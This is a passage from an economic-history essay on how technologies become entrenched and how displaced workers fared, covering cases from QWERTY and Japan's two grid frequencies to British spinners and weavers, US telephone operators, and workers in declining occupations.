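The economist Brian Arthur showed how this could happen in general. Puffert reproduces an example in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 in value for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten adopters, so it would be the better choice once more than thirty people had it. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second. Each later user chooses A for the same reason, so B never reaches thirty users.

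In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed David's history of QWERTY. David had relied on a wartime US Navy experiment in which typists retrained on a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak, and supposedly recovered the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy's report, as they recount in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists had improved by 75% on Dvorak's keyboard, compared with 28% for eighteen typists who had extra training on QWERTY. But the experimenters had measured the two groups differently, in a way that cut the QWERTY group's reported gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his layout and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself as a Navy lieutenant commander.

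That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a better test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the new layout. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

Liebowitz and Margolis also replied to Arthur that if B will eventually be better, its owner can sell it at a loss to the first thirty users and make a profit later. This is a good reply when somebody owns B and knows how good it will be. It is less helpful when the harm is hidden, because nobody can advertise a product as safer until they know that the usual one is dangerous. Even once the harm is known, buyers may not pay extra to avoid it if it falls on bystanders, as with smog.

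Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right about the cost of switching but never dealt with David's claim about typing teachers. He cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found a difference of a few per cent or less. QWERTY is therefore a reasonable example of an early choice that lasted, but not of a serious harm that people couldn't correct. Computers have made it almost free to change a keyboard's layout, yet hardly anyone does, so either the benefit is very small or the obstacle is retraining.

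### Japan's two frequencies

Japan's electricity supply is a more expensive example. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, and power stations can share a grid directly only if they run at the same frequency. In 1895, Tokyo's main electric company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). Two years later, Osaka's bought American generators that ran at 60 hertz, and Japan still has both frequencies.

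*Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* (Xia, 2024) describes the government's several attempts to choose a single frequency. In 1908 the ministry in charge asked a new hydroelectric company near Osaka to use 50 hertz. The company refused because few customers outside Tokyo could use 50-hertz power. In 1914 a committee recommended 50 hertz for the whole country, but wartime industry needed power urgently, and the government dropped the plan in 1919. When an earthquake blacked out Tokyo in 1923, Nagoya and Osaka had electricity to spare but couldn't send it, partly because of the difference in frequency.

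The next year, experts estimated that converting Japan to 50 hertz would cost 37 million yen, and converting it to 60 hertz would cost 24 million. They also considered a compromise of 55 hertz. The government decided it could not afford any of these conversions. It chose 50 hertz in 1942 and 60 hertz in 1945, but carried out neither plan.

In March 2011 another earthquake knocked out power stations in eastern Japan, and Tokyo had ten days of rolling blackouts while the west had surplus power. A year later the national energy agency estimated that extending 60 hertz to the whole country would cost about 10 trillion yen, and called the idea unrealistic, according to Kyodo News' *Unifying Japan's power frequencies would cost 10 trillion yen* (2012). The estimate did not include the equipment factories would have to replace.

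Prices rose enormously after 1924, so it is fairer to compare each cost with the size of the economy. Converting to 60 hertz would have cost roughly 0.15% of a year's national income in 1924 and about 2% in 2012. The two estimates may not cover quite the same equipment, but the cost relative to income seems to have grown more than tenfold.

Japan has compensated for the split instead of ending it. Converter stations turn power from one frequency into the other, and in 2012 a government panel backed a plan to double their capacity from 1,040 to 2,100 megawatts (Fairley, 2012, *Electrical Upgrade Prescribed for Japan's Crimped Grid*). Capacity has since reached that level, and new stations from Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric should add another 900 megawatts by the end of March 2028. Converters are a sensible late correction, but the added capacity came too late to help during the blackouts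 of 2011.

Rapid electrification made Japan's lack of a standard frequency more expensive to fix, but did not cause it. About 89% of Japanese households had electricity by 1935, compared with 44% in Britain, which began standardising its frequencies in the 1920s, when it still had relatively little to convert. Germany had reached 85% without the same problem, because its two big manufacturers had settled on 50 hertz in the 1900s.

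Late conversion is also possible. Japan converted the whole island of Kyushu in the 1950s for about 110 billion yen, and Brazil finished moving to a single frequency in 1978. Xia doubts that Japan needs to unify its two frequencies now, because its electricity supply is among the most reliable in the world and great earthquakes are rare.

### Does faster spread deepen entrenchment?

In Arthur's example, technology A's lead depends on how many people adopt it, not on how many years pass. If people adopt it five times as fast, A builds the same lead in a fifth of the time, but testing B may take just as long as before. Puffert notes that David made this point in 1987, arguing that lock-in could happen before anyone knew how well the alternatives would work.

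Nuclear power may be an example. The usual type of reactor, cooled by ordinary water, was first developed for submarines. According to research by Robin Cowan that Puffert describes, governments rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War to show off a peaceful use of nuclear technology. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the rational choice. Cowan believes other designs could have turned out better with the same amount of work, but they never received it, so it is hard to be sure.

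When a technology spreads fast, its equipment is also newer on average. In the example at the start, when the correction arrives after ten years, the average user of the slow technology has had it for almost ten years, while the average user of the fast one has had it for about five. If the equipment lasts twenty years, the owners of the fast technology have more to lose by scrapping it, and there are far more of them.

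Some kinds of entrenchment need time as well as users. Americans took decades to build the suburbs that made the car hard to give up. After an eight-year transition, most of the people who knew the old way of working are still around and many could go back to it, but after forty years most of them have retired. Technologies often spread fast because people don't have to rebuild anything around them, which should also make them easier to give up, unless a company has already dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

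A late correction can still succeed, as it did on the American railways. Their network grew very quickly and had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s. Once long-distance traffic made the differences costly, the companies cooperated, and in 1886 railways across the South shifted one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Spain has a similar problem with its wide gauge but has not converted its network, which would cost about $5 billion by the estimate Puffert gives.

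Faster spread probably makes a technology harder to remove when each user has to buy something expensive and durable, or when users need the same system as everyone else. Without those conditions, a technology that has spread quickly may be easier to remove than one that people have gradually arranged their lives around.

### When speed would not matter

Faster spread would do no damage if every part of the response sped up in the same proportion. If the response to the 8-year technology took two years instead of ten, the correction would arrive at 14% adoption, just as it does for the slower technology. Fast spread would then be safer, because people would have used the technology for only about 2.7 million user-years before the correction, instead of 13 million. The response could speed up this much when a harm shows up immediately and a single company can fix it, as with a fault in an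 app. It is much less likely to do so when a legislature has to agree.

Speed would also matter little if a correction worked as well at 93% adoption as at 14% and nothing irreversible happened in the meantime. A free software update, for example, can reach every user almost as easily as a few. But if the update came later, more people would suffer the harm first, and they would need compensation for whatever it could not undo.

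A correction can also be ready before the technology spreads. Drug companies must test a new medicine before selling it, so a danger found in the trials need not reach the public, even if the medicine would have been popular. Testing only helps with harms that someone thought to look for and that appear during the trial.

Finally, a response can be so slow that even a gradual transition is over before it arrives. Ogburn estimated that American workmen's compensation laws came 45 to 65 years late. On the 40-year curve, if a harm were recognised at 5% adoption, a correction 45 years later would arrive at about 88% adoption, and one 65 years later at almost 99%. Slowing the technology would have achieved very little unless the states had also acted faster.

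## Workers displaced by machine spinning and weaving

Workers can leave a trade as soon as its wages fall, without waiting for a new law. Many British textile workers had to try this during the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over their work. Spinning machines displaced women who spun yarn at home, starting in the 1770s. Power looms displaced hand-loom weavers, many of them men, mostly after 1820. Power looms took over more slowly than spinning machines had, so comparing the two trades is one way to see whether workers cope better when a technology spreads gradually.

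### The end of hand spinning

About 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun yarn by hand around 1770. The Cambridge historian Benjamin Schneider gives this estimate in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*. Nearly all the spinners were women and children. Spinning was probably the largest source of work outside farming, and families relied on it most in the months when farms had little work for women.

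The spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once, the water frame used a water wheel instead of human muscle, and the mule made finer yarn. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. An anonymous observer who watched girls working jennies around 1794 reckoned that each did the work of a hundred hand spinners (*Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794*, Modern History Sourcebook). The observer disliked the machines and was guessing, so the figure may be too high for that date. But even a tenfold gain would put most hand spinners out of work unless weavers could use ten times as much yarn.

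Nobody collected unemployment statistics, so Schneider relied on more than 200 written sources. Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden still found only a few places where women's work was scarce or seasonal, though he covered fewer places than Young. By the 1830s all spinning was done in factories.

The whole transition therefore took about sixty years, but a single town could lose its hand-spinning work much faster. Cotton spinning was the first to move to machines, and an earlier version of Schneider's study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first effects on households to the 1780s. The economic historian William Cunningham writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that in Reading, a wool town, spinning work was plentiful and well paid in 1793 but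 much harder to get soon afterwards.

In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief published the answers to a survey that had asked parishes about work for women. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14% had no work for women and 34% had little or irregular work. Some 19%, including some of that 34%, had only seasonal work. These percentages give villages and towns equal weight, and farms were also hiring fewer women by then. Schneider's best evidence therefore comes from places that appear in both Young's books and the survey. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, only one had little or irregular work, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

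Most of the women looking for work in the 1830s were too young to have been incumbent workers, the people already in an occupation when a new technology reaches it. By then the spinners of 1770 were old or dead, and it was their granddaughters who did not have enough work.

Factory jobs could not make up for the loss of hand spinning. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, estimate that factories paid about twice as much in the 1790s as hand spinning had paid on average over the century. But there were far fewer factory jobs, and the first mills stood beside fast rivers in places like the Peak District, while hand spinners lived all over Britain. Mill owners wanted many women and children but few men, so a farm labourer's family could not easily move to a mill, and some owners used parish orphans instead. In 1851 textile factories employed less than 1% of the population,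 and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Machines were not the only cause of the distress. Cunningham writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that war interrupted wool supplies from Germany and Spain, and that the wool trade was moving from southern and eastern England to Yorkshire. In the eastern counties, a spinner's pay had fallen to fourpence a day, from seven or eight pence forty years earlier. The war and the move to Yorkshire help explain the crisis of the 1790s, but not why the work had still not returned forty years later.

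### How parish relief replaced spinning income

The main response came from the parishes. Since 1601 each English parish had been required to tax property to support its poor. On 6 May 1795 the magistrates of Berkshire met in Speenhamland and agreed on a scale of allowances. If a household's income fell below a minimum based on the price of bread and the size of the family, the parish would make up the difference.

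Bread was very expensive that year, but the loss of spinning had also left families with less to spend on it. The observer of 1794 thought a mother and four children had been able to earn six or seven shillings a week by spinning. Without that income, the family had to live on the father's wage. Farm labourers' real wages in fifteen southern counties had also fallen by about 19% since the late 1760s, according to the economic historian George Boyer. The allowances usually supplemented the man's earnings, so they compensated families for lost spinning income only indirectly.

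Boyer also points out that parishes usually adopted such scales only in years of high food prices. Payments to large families and to farm workers without winter work lasted longer. National spending on poor relief rose from 1.0% of GDP around 1750 to 2.7% around 1820. Some of this money helped employers, because farmers who dominated parish government could lay off workers in winter and let other taxpayers help feed them.

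Cunningham argued in *The Industrial Revolution* that relief allowances also "smoothed the way" for mechanised spinning by easing distress and preventing protest. He added that the idler women were content to live on relief and even destroyed their wheels. That sounds like the view of someone who resented paying for relief, and women who could no longer earn anything by spinning had little reason to keep their wheels.

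The main argument has some statistical support. *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (Greif and Iyigun, 2012) compared 39 English counties between 1650 and 1830. Counties with more money for poor relief later had fewer food riots, and they also had more patents. But for most years the study had data only on how much local tax a county raised, not on how much of it went to the poor. Food rioters were also usually angry about the price of bread, not about spinning jennies. Workers did smash spinning machines in the 1770s, but the study's main measure of unrest does not cover such attacks.

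The dates are a further difficulty. *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, a later paper by Greif and Iyigun, found that relief stopped reducing unrest around 1800. Cotton spinners had lost much of their work before the Speenhamland meeting, so the argument fits wool best, and only for a few years. Relief plausibly made it easier for southern wool towns to accept the jenny in the 1790s, but it probably made little difference to the mechanisation of spinning as a whole.

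Parishes responded quickly because they already had a tax and officials to hand out the money. But they did nothing to create new work for women, and poor relief did not last as long as the harm. Parliament restricted relief in 1834, and real relief spending per person fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841.

### The golden age of the hand-loom weaver

Spinning machines made yarn cheap, but people still had to weave it by hand. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, describes what happened to these weavers. In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about as much as a building labourer. From the late 1790s weavers earned more than labourers for about twenty years, and in the best years two or three times as much. The number of hand-loom weavers peaked at almost a quarter of a million between 1810 and 1820.

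In *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, Humphries and Schneider (2021) suggest that the government refused to limit spinning machines after a parliamentary inquiry in 1780 partly because weavers were prospering. A ban would have protected women's spinning work but deprived male weavers of cheap yarn.

High wages also made it worth replacing the weavers. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, spent about £30,000 on power looms in the 1780s and early 1790s without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks, a manufacturer in Stockport, patented a more successful design in 1803, but it was slower than a good hand weaver, who sent the shuttle across the loom about 65 times a minute, allowing for time spent setting up and mending threads, compared with 35 for Horrocks's loom.

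Horrocks's loom could still compete because a factory could hire women at lower wages and run it for twelve to fourteen hours a day, while a hand weaver worked nine and a half. Another new machine coated the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom, which saved so much time that one weaver with an assistant could run two looms. Over a thirteen-hour day, two of Horrocks's looms would make about one and a half times as much cloth as one hand weaver.

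Allen calculated how fast a power loom had to run to earn its owner a 15% return, about what investors expected. At the prices and wages of 1800 to 1814, the shuttle had to cross the loom 38 times a minute. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the shuttle would have had to cross about 64 times a minute, a speed Allen thinks no power loom reached until 1822. On this account, the boom in hand weaving brought the power loom forward by almost twenty years.

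Allen similarly argues that high wages led inventors to develop the spinning jenny. Humphries and Schneider (2018) dispute this in *Spinning the industrial revolution* because they found that hand spinners were badly paid. Allen's case is stronger for weavers, since two separate methods of estimating their earnings both show a boom.

Engineers raised the power loom's average speed from about 76 shuttle crossings a minute after improvements in 1822 to 100 by 1836 and 130 after 1842. Hand-loom weavers' earnings fell after the war with France ended in 1815 and collapsed in the 1820s. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand-loom weaver. The number of weavers fell later than their pay, and Allen says the power loom had driven cotton hand weavers out of business by the 1840s.

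Handloom weaving was in trouble before power looms were common. In 1813 about 10,000 weavers went on strike over pay, and some went to prison because organising a strike was a crime. Cunningham notes in *The Industrial Revolution* that machinery could not have caused their distress, since the power loom was still at an early stage. Too many people had taken up weaving, and the power loom later made their situation much worse.

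### How many power looms were there?

Published counts of power looms differ, partly because they cover different areas and partly because nobody made a full count in the early years. The earliest figures below come from Richard Guest's 1823 account of the cotton trade, also available in the Modern History Sourcebook. R. A. Slaney, a member of parliament, gave estimates for 1820 and 1829 to the House of Commons. Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent* quotes conflicting figures for about 1830 from Porter and Ellison. The 1850 figure comes from *Power Loom*, a page on the Spartacus Educational website, which is a weaker source than the others.

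| Date | Power looms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1818, Manchester area | about 2,000 | Guest |
| 1820 | 14,150 | Slaney |
| 1821, Manchester area | 5,732 | Guest |
| 1823 | at least 10,000 | Guest |
| 1829 | 55,500 | Slaney |
| About 1830 | 50,500 | Porter |
| 1829 | 80,000 | Ellison |
| 1833 | about 100,000 | Ellison |
| 1850 | 250,000 | Spartacus Educational |

Even the higher figure for power looms in 1829 is well below the number of hand looms, which Schulze-Gaevernitz puts at 250,000 in 1830. He also says that machines replaced labour much more slowly in weaving than in spinning. Counting looms understates the speed of the change, because power looms were also getting faster. Between 1820 and 1850 the number of power looms grew about eighteenfold. If the typical loom's speed increased as much as that of the best looms, their combined capacity grew about thirty-five-fold.

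### Why people stayed, and why others joined

There were about a quarter of a million hand-loom weavers in 1820, and about as many hand looms in 1830. If weavers worked for forty years and their ages were evenly spread, retirement alone would have removed a quarter of them by 1830. Since their number hardly changed, roughly 60,000 people must have joined during the decade in which wages collapsed. The counts are too rough to give a precise figure, but many people were clearly still taking up the trade.

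Weaving was overcrowded partly because it was easy to learn and weavers taught it to their children. A boy who started during the boom was still young in the 1820s but knew no other trade. People who had lost work elsewhere also moved into the kind of weaving most like their old job. When the wool trade left the eastern counties, many of its weavers took up silk, as Cunningham describes in *The Industrial Revolution*, and silk weaving became overcrowded too.

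Male weavers could not easily get jobs in the factories, though their daughters might. Most workers in the cotton-weaving mills were women, and Guest wrote that a boy or girl of fourteen or fifteen could run two power looms.

Low wages also kept the hand loom in use. Cunningham reports in *The Industrial Revolution* that for some kinds of cotton cloth, hand weavers worked so cheaply that machinery did not pay. Allen's best example is Irish linen. Manufacturers in Ulster could have used cotton power looms with only small changes, but in the 1840s they still paid men about a shilling a day to weave by hand. After the Famine reduced the population, wages rose and the manufacturers began to buy power looms.

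Falling wages should encourage workers to leave a trade, but among the weavers they also allowed the old trade to survive for longer, so parents could still find work for a child at the loom. Men, at least, had alternatives, since building labourers' pay was rising. But a weaver of fifty might not have been strong enough for building work, and leaving would have meant giving up the trade in which his whole family earned its living.

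### Engels' pause

The weavers' poverty is part of a larger debate about who gained from the Industrial Revolution. In a 2009 paper, Allen used the term "Engels' pause" for the decades in which British output grew much faster than wages. He estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. The term refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845, just as wages were starting to catch up.

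Other economists think wages recovered sooner. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, rejects the idea that the average worker waited fifty years for a rise. It cites an article that found larger material gains after 1820 than earlier optimists had claimed, and another study that found little change in workers' share of national income between 1820 and 1870. If these findings are right, wages roughly kept pace with output after 1820, and the pause in wage growth would have been about twenty years shorter. But neither finding covers the period from 1780 to 1820, when most hand spinners lost their work.

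The average also matters less for displaced workers than the dispute might suggest. Boyer reports that by the 1820s farm labourers in the north and midlands earned about 50% more in real terms than in 1770, while wages in the south were still below their 1770 level. Wage figures leave out people with no wage. If a labourer's pay stayed the same while his wife lost her spinning income, a wage index would show no change even though the family was poorer. Schneider's work is therefore a reason to think living standards were worse than the wage figures imply, especially in the south.

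### Did the weavers benefit from a slower change?

The weavers had advantages over the spinners besides time. They were mostly men, so they could at least look for building work. Many lived in Lancashire, where towns were growing, and thousands of them could strike together. Spinners worked alone in villages across the country, and officials could easily overlook them because their husbands and fathers still had jobs.

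These differences make it impossible to say how much of the spinners' hardship came from the speed of the change. Women in the rural south would have had trouble finding other work even if the jenny had spread half as fast. A slower change would have let more of them keep spinning into old age, but it would not have created mill jobs in Suffolk for their granddaughters.

The weavers' case is better evidence because its outcome is unexpected. Their work was mechanized more slowly and they had better alternatives, yet many still ended up close to subsistence. A gradual transition gives workers time to leave a trade, but new workers can keep joining it in the meantime. If far fewer people had taken up weaving after 1815, the trade could have shrunk largely through retirement, and those who remained would have faced less competition for the remaining hand work.

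A government commissioner later concluded that the best way to help the weavers was to help them move into other work. That advice would have been most useful around 1815, when pay had begun to fall but the power loom was still rare.

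## Workers and the dial telephone, factory electricity and the computer

Power looms took decades to replace hand-loom weavers, but a dial exchange could replace most of a city's telephone operators in a few minutes. AT&T spent two or three years preparing each exchange, but on the day of the switch engineers only had to cut the wires to the switchboards and connect them to the new machines.

Economists have studied what happened next in unusual detail, along with later changes such as the arrival of computers. Their work shows that employment in a city can recover, and a new generation can find jobs, while the displaced workers never regain what they lost.

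### City by city to the dial telephone

The change was slow across the United States as a whole because AT&T converted the big cities first. About 32% of its telephones had dials in 1930 and 60% in 1940. Similar places could change many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, and Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, got it in March 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to measure the effect on workers. They took the dates from company records and more than 26,000 pages of old newspapers. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where the whole city usually changed over at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed over. Using complete census records from 1910 to 1940, they compared each of the 261 before and after the change, with the other cities as a control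 group.

Telephone operators were mostly young, white, American-born women, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. In 1920 about 4% of working women in this group were operators. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps 14% of women in this group born around 1900 did the job at some point.

After a city switched to dial service, its number of young operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% and did not recover. The telephone company still needed operators for long-distance calls and emergencies, but it preferred experienced women for this work. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry still rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than AT&T was automating it. The number then fell to 153,000 during the 1930s.

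### The operators ten years later

Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared most of them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

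Operators whose city had changed over to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Women who had been over 25 at the start did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the change made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less than they would have otherwise.

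These pay figures are rough, because the census did not ask about income until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each woman the 1940 median pay of women in her occupation. A former operator who had just become a typist is therefore counted as earning a typical typist's pay, although she may have started on less.

The average losses also look small partly because many women stopped working anyway. Only 41% of the women in the sample, including the neighbours, had a job ten years later. A woman who had planned to stay at the switchboard lost much more than the average.

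In a government survey published in 1933, 78 displaced operators from two cities described their situation a year after losing their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed for a time or were earning less. The companies had at least anticipated the problem and asked local businesses to help find jobs for the women.

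The national change was slow, so a displaced operator from Lawrence could in theory have worked in Lowell for another fourteen years. Older operators did become more likely to move away. Hotels, hospitals and large firms were also hiring operators with the same skill for their own switchboards, and the number of these jobs grew from about 6,000 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940. But few displaced operators ended up in these jobs, and they were hardly more likely than others to do so.

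### The young women who came next

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. Their employment rate stayed about the same, even though the lost jobs would have employed around 2% of those at work. More of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, were more likely to work in restaurants, and their occupations typically paid about 2% less than before. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into office work that paid about as well as switchboard work.

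The finding that employment held up is somewhat uncertain. The best estimate of the change in the employment rate is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error only just excludes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The evidence on wages is weaker. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear drop in 1940, but could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed such workers in that city before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for example. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that employers had wanted these workers all along but had been losing them to the telephone company. This is plausible, though census records show where the women worked but not why employers hired them.

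Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men. It also depended on the state of the economy. In the cities hit hardest in the first years of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the change to dial, and it fell further where the local slump was deeper. The machines and the pace were the same as elsewhere, but fewer employers were hiring.

AT&T converted larger cities one exchange at a time, which allows a partial test of whether abruptness mattered. Young women's employment did not fall there either, so a more gradual change seems to have made little difference to new workers. Feigenbaum and Gross did not repeat the test for incumbent operators, who had more to gain from extra time.

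### Factory jobs after 1900 and computer jobs after 1980

New technologies also create demand for some kinds of work, and workers can take a long time to move into them. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two such cases in the United States: the change in manufacturing after 1900, when factories adopted electric motors and assembly lines, and the spread of computing and communications technology after 1980.

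They measured each occupation's exposure to the new technology by looking at where its members worked:

exposure = sum over all industries of (share of the occupation's workers in the industry × importance of the technology to the industry)

For the early period, importance is 1 for manufacturing industries and 0 for all others, so an occupation's exposure is the share of its workers who were in manufacturing. Machinists and toolmakers have high exposure. For the later period, importance is the share of an industry's costs that went on computing and communications. If half of an occupation's workers were in an industry where this share was 10% and half were in one where it was 2%, the occupation's exposure would be 6%. Scientists, instructors and managers have high exposure in this period.

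Adão and colleagues then estimated how much faster employment and pay grew in an occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. (The article prints the 40-year employment effects as 0.2% and 0.1%, but they are changes in logarithms, so they mean roughly 20% and 10%.)

| | Manufacturing, from 1900 | Computing, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, first 20 years | rose quickly | no clear change |
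| Employment, after 40 years | about 20% higher | about 10% higher |
| Relative pay | little change by 1930 | rose quickly in the 1980s, drifted back after 2000 |
| Employment response of workers under 30, compared with older workers | 21% larger | 124% larger |

The pay result for the early period comes from average manufacturing wages, because the census has no income data from that early. Counting all of manufacturing as exposed is also crude, because the First World War raised demand for factory workers too, but the employment results were similar when Adão and colleagues measured exposure by how much electricity an industry used. They studied only men, so the results omit the telephone operators and most typists.

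In the age comparison, "older" means aged 30 to 64 at the time of each census. A man of 64 in 2019 was only 25 in 1980, so none of the original older workers were left in the group by the end of the period. A separate analysis by year of birth avoids this problem. In that analysis, men of all generations moved into the growing occupations together after 1900, whereas after 1980 the growth came from each new generation being more likely to enter them than the last.

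### Why slow diffusion does not explain the difference

Pay for people who worked with computers jumped in the 1980s, but employment responded only after 2000. If computers had simply spread slowly, demand for these workers would have risen slowly, and pay and employment would have risen gradually together. Adão and colleagues conclude that employers wanted these workers early on but too few people could do the work.

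Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity spread through firms faster than computers did. Yet older men moved into the growing jobs more easily in the age of electricity. This is also some evidence against the view that speed is what hurts incumbent workers.

Adão and colleagues explain the difference by skill specificity, which is how far the skills a technology rewards differ from those used in the rest of the economy. To measure it, they divided the work of each occupation into manual, routine and cognitive tasks, and calculated the distance between any two occupations:

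distance = sum over the three kinds of task of x × ln(x / y)

Here x is the share of a task in one occupation and y is its share in the other. Suppose a job is 60% manual, 30% routine and 10% cognitive. Its distance is 0.04 from a job with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and 0.90 from one with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%.

The occupations that gained most from computing were unusually far from the rest of the economy by this measure, while those that gained from the new factory methods were not. Among the computing occupations, one standard deviation more exposure raised employment by about 13% over the period for an occupation at an average distance from the others. For one that was a standard deviation further away, employment rose by only about 5%, and pay rose more instead. This difference is only borderline significant.

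A bigger problem is that nobody has good data on the tasks people did in 1900. Adão and colleagues used late-twentieth-century task ratings for both periods, so their figure for a machinist in 1900 describes the work of machinists several generations later. They assume the ranking of occupations has stayed roughly the same, which is reasonable for comparing farm labourers with scientists but less so for jobs that machinery has transformed.

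### A model with old and new generations

Adão and colleagues built an overlapping-generations model to show how skill specificity could produce both patterns. In the model, young workers continually replace old ones. People choose their skills once, when they start work, and can later change jobs only as far as those skills allow. A new technology arrives all at once and makes one kind of work more productive.

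Let a be the percentage rise in productivity, w the immediate rise in that work's relative pay, and n the immediate rise in its relative employment. For small changes, the model gives two equations:

employers' demand: n = (θ − 1)a − θw

incumbents' response: n = ηw

θ is how easily employers can replace one kind of work with the other, and η is how readily incumbents change jobs when relative pay changes. The more specific the skills, the lower η is. Putting the two equations together gives w = (θ − 1)a / (θ + η). The table shows what this means for a 10% rise in productivity with θ = 3, the value that Adão and colleagues use.

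| How readily incumbents move (η) | Immediate rise in relative pay | Immediate rise in relative employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Very large | almost 0% | almost 20% |

When incumbents can't move, the pay gap is large and lasting, which encourages young people to train for the new work. As they replace older workers, employment in the new work rises and the gap narrows. This takes decades, because only about one worker in 36 is replaced each year. With η at 0, people already working when the technology arrives can expect to miss about half of the adjustment. Raising η to 3 would reduce the welfare loss from the delay by about a third.

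In this model, technology spreads instantly, yet the labour market can still take a generation to adjust, which is a problem for any theory based only on the speed of diffusion. The case for skill specificity as the main cause is weaker. The model matches the evidence well only when η is set to 0 for computing and infinity for manufacturing, and Adão and colleagues concede that they cannot say how much of the gap between these values the difference in tasks explains. They also leave open whether AI will be more like the computer or the factory motor.

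### People in shrinking occupations

Adão and colleagues studied the occupations that grew, so their results do not show how much people lost in those that shrank. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, measured these losses in Sweden, where official records cover the whole population. They followed people from 1985, when they were 25 to 36 years old, until 2013.

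An occupation counted as declining if its American equivalent lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 1984 and 2016. Typists, office telephone operators, machine fitters and seamstresses were in this group. About 13% of Swedish employees worked in such occupations in 1985, including 8% in occupations where technology probably contributed to the decline.

Over the 28 years, workers in declining occupations earned about 5% less than people of the same sex and similar age, education, location and initial earnings, a loss of nearly a year and a half's pay. Compared with people who also did similar work in similar industries, they lost only about 2%. Most coped by changing occupation. Extra time unemployed accounts for about a third of the working time they lost, and retraining for just under a tenth.

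The lowest-paid third of workers within each occupation lost more, between 8% and 11%, or roughly two to three years' pay. A simple economic model predicts the opposite, that the best typists should lose the most because they are unlikely to be as good at their next job. Edin and colleagues think the model is wrong because it leaves out the cost of changing jobs. A weaker worker may take longer to find a new job, and can lose more from the delay than a good typist loses by giving up typing.

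Not all of these occupations shrank because of computers, but Edin and colleagues found broadly similar losses when they tried three separate ways of identifying jobs that technology had replaced. Sweden's strong unions and well-funded retraining may have limited the losses, although the same researchers found similarly modest average losses in less precise American data. As with the telephone operators, the losses depended on the state of the economy, and they were worse during Sweden's deep recession in the early 1990s and the milder one of 2008.

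Average losses were generally smaller than those other researchers have found after mass layoffs. Edin and colleagues point out that when an occupation shrinks gradually, employers can hire fewer people and let existing workers retire, and workers can find new jobs before they lose their old ones.

### The China shock

The sudden growth of Chinese imports after 2000 shows what can happen when there is less time to adjust. The imports removed factory jobs quickly, although they were not a new technology. China's share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007. Many economists had expected displaced workers to find jobs in other industries or other parts of the country. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed in 2013 that other jobs had not made up for the lost factory work in the areas most exposed to Chinese competition.

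*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) revisits these areas with records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It measures an area's exposure by its mix of industries in 2000 and how much Chinese imports grew in each one, so the measure resembles the one Adão and colleagues used for occupations.

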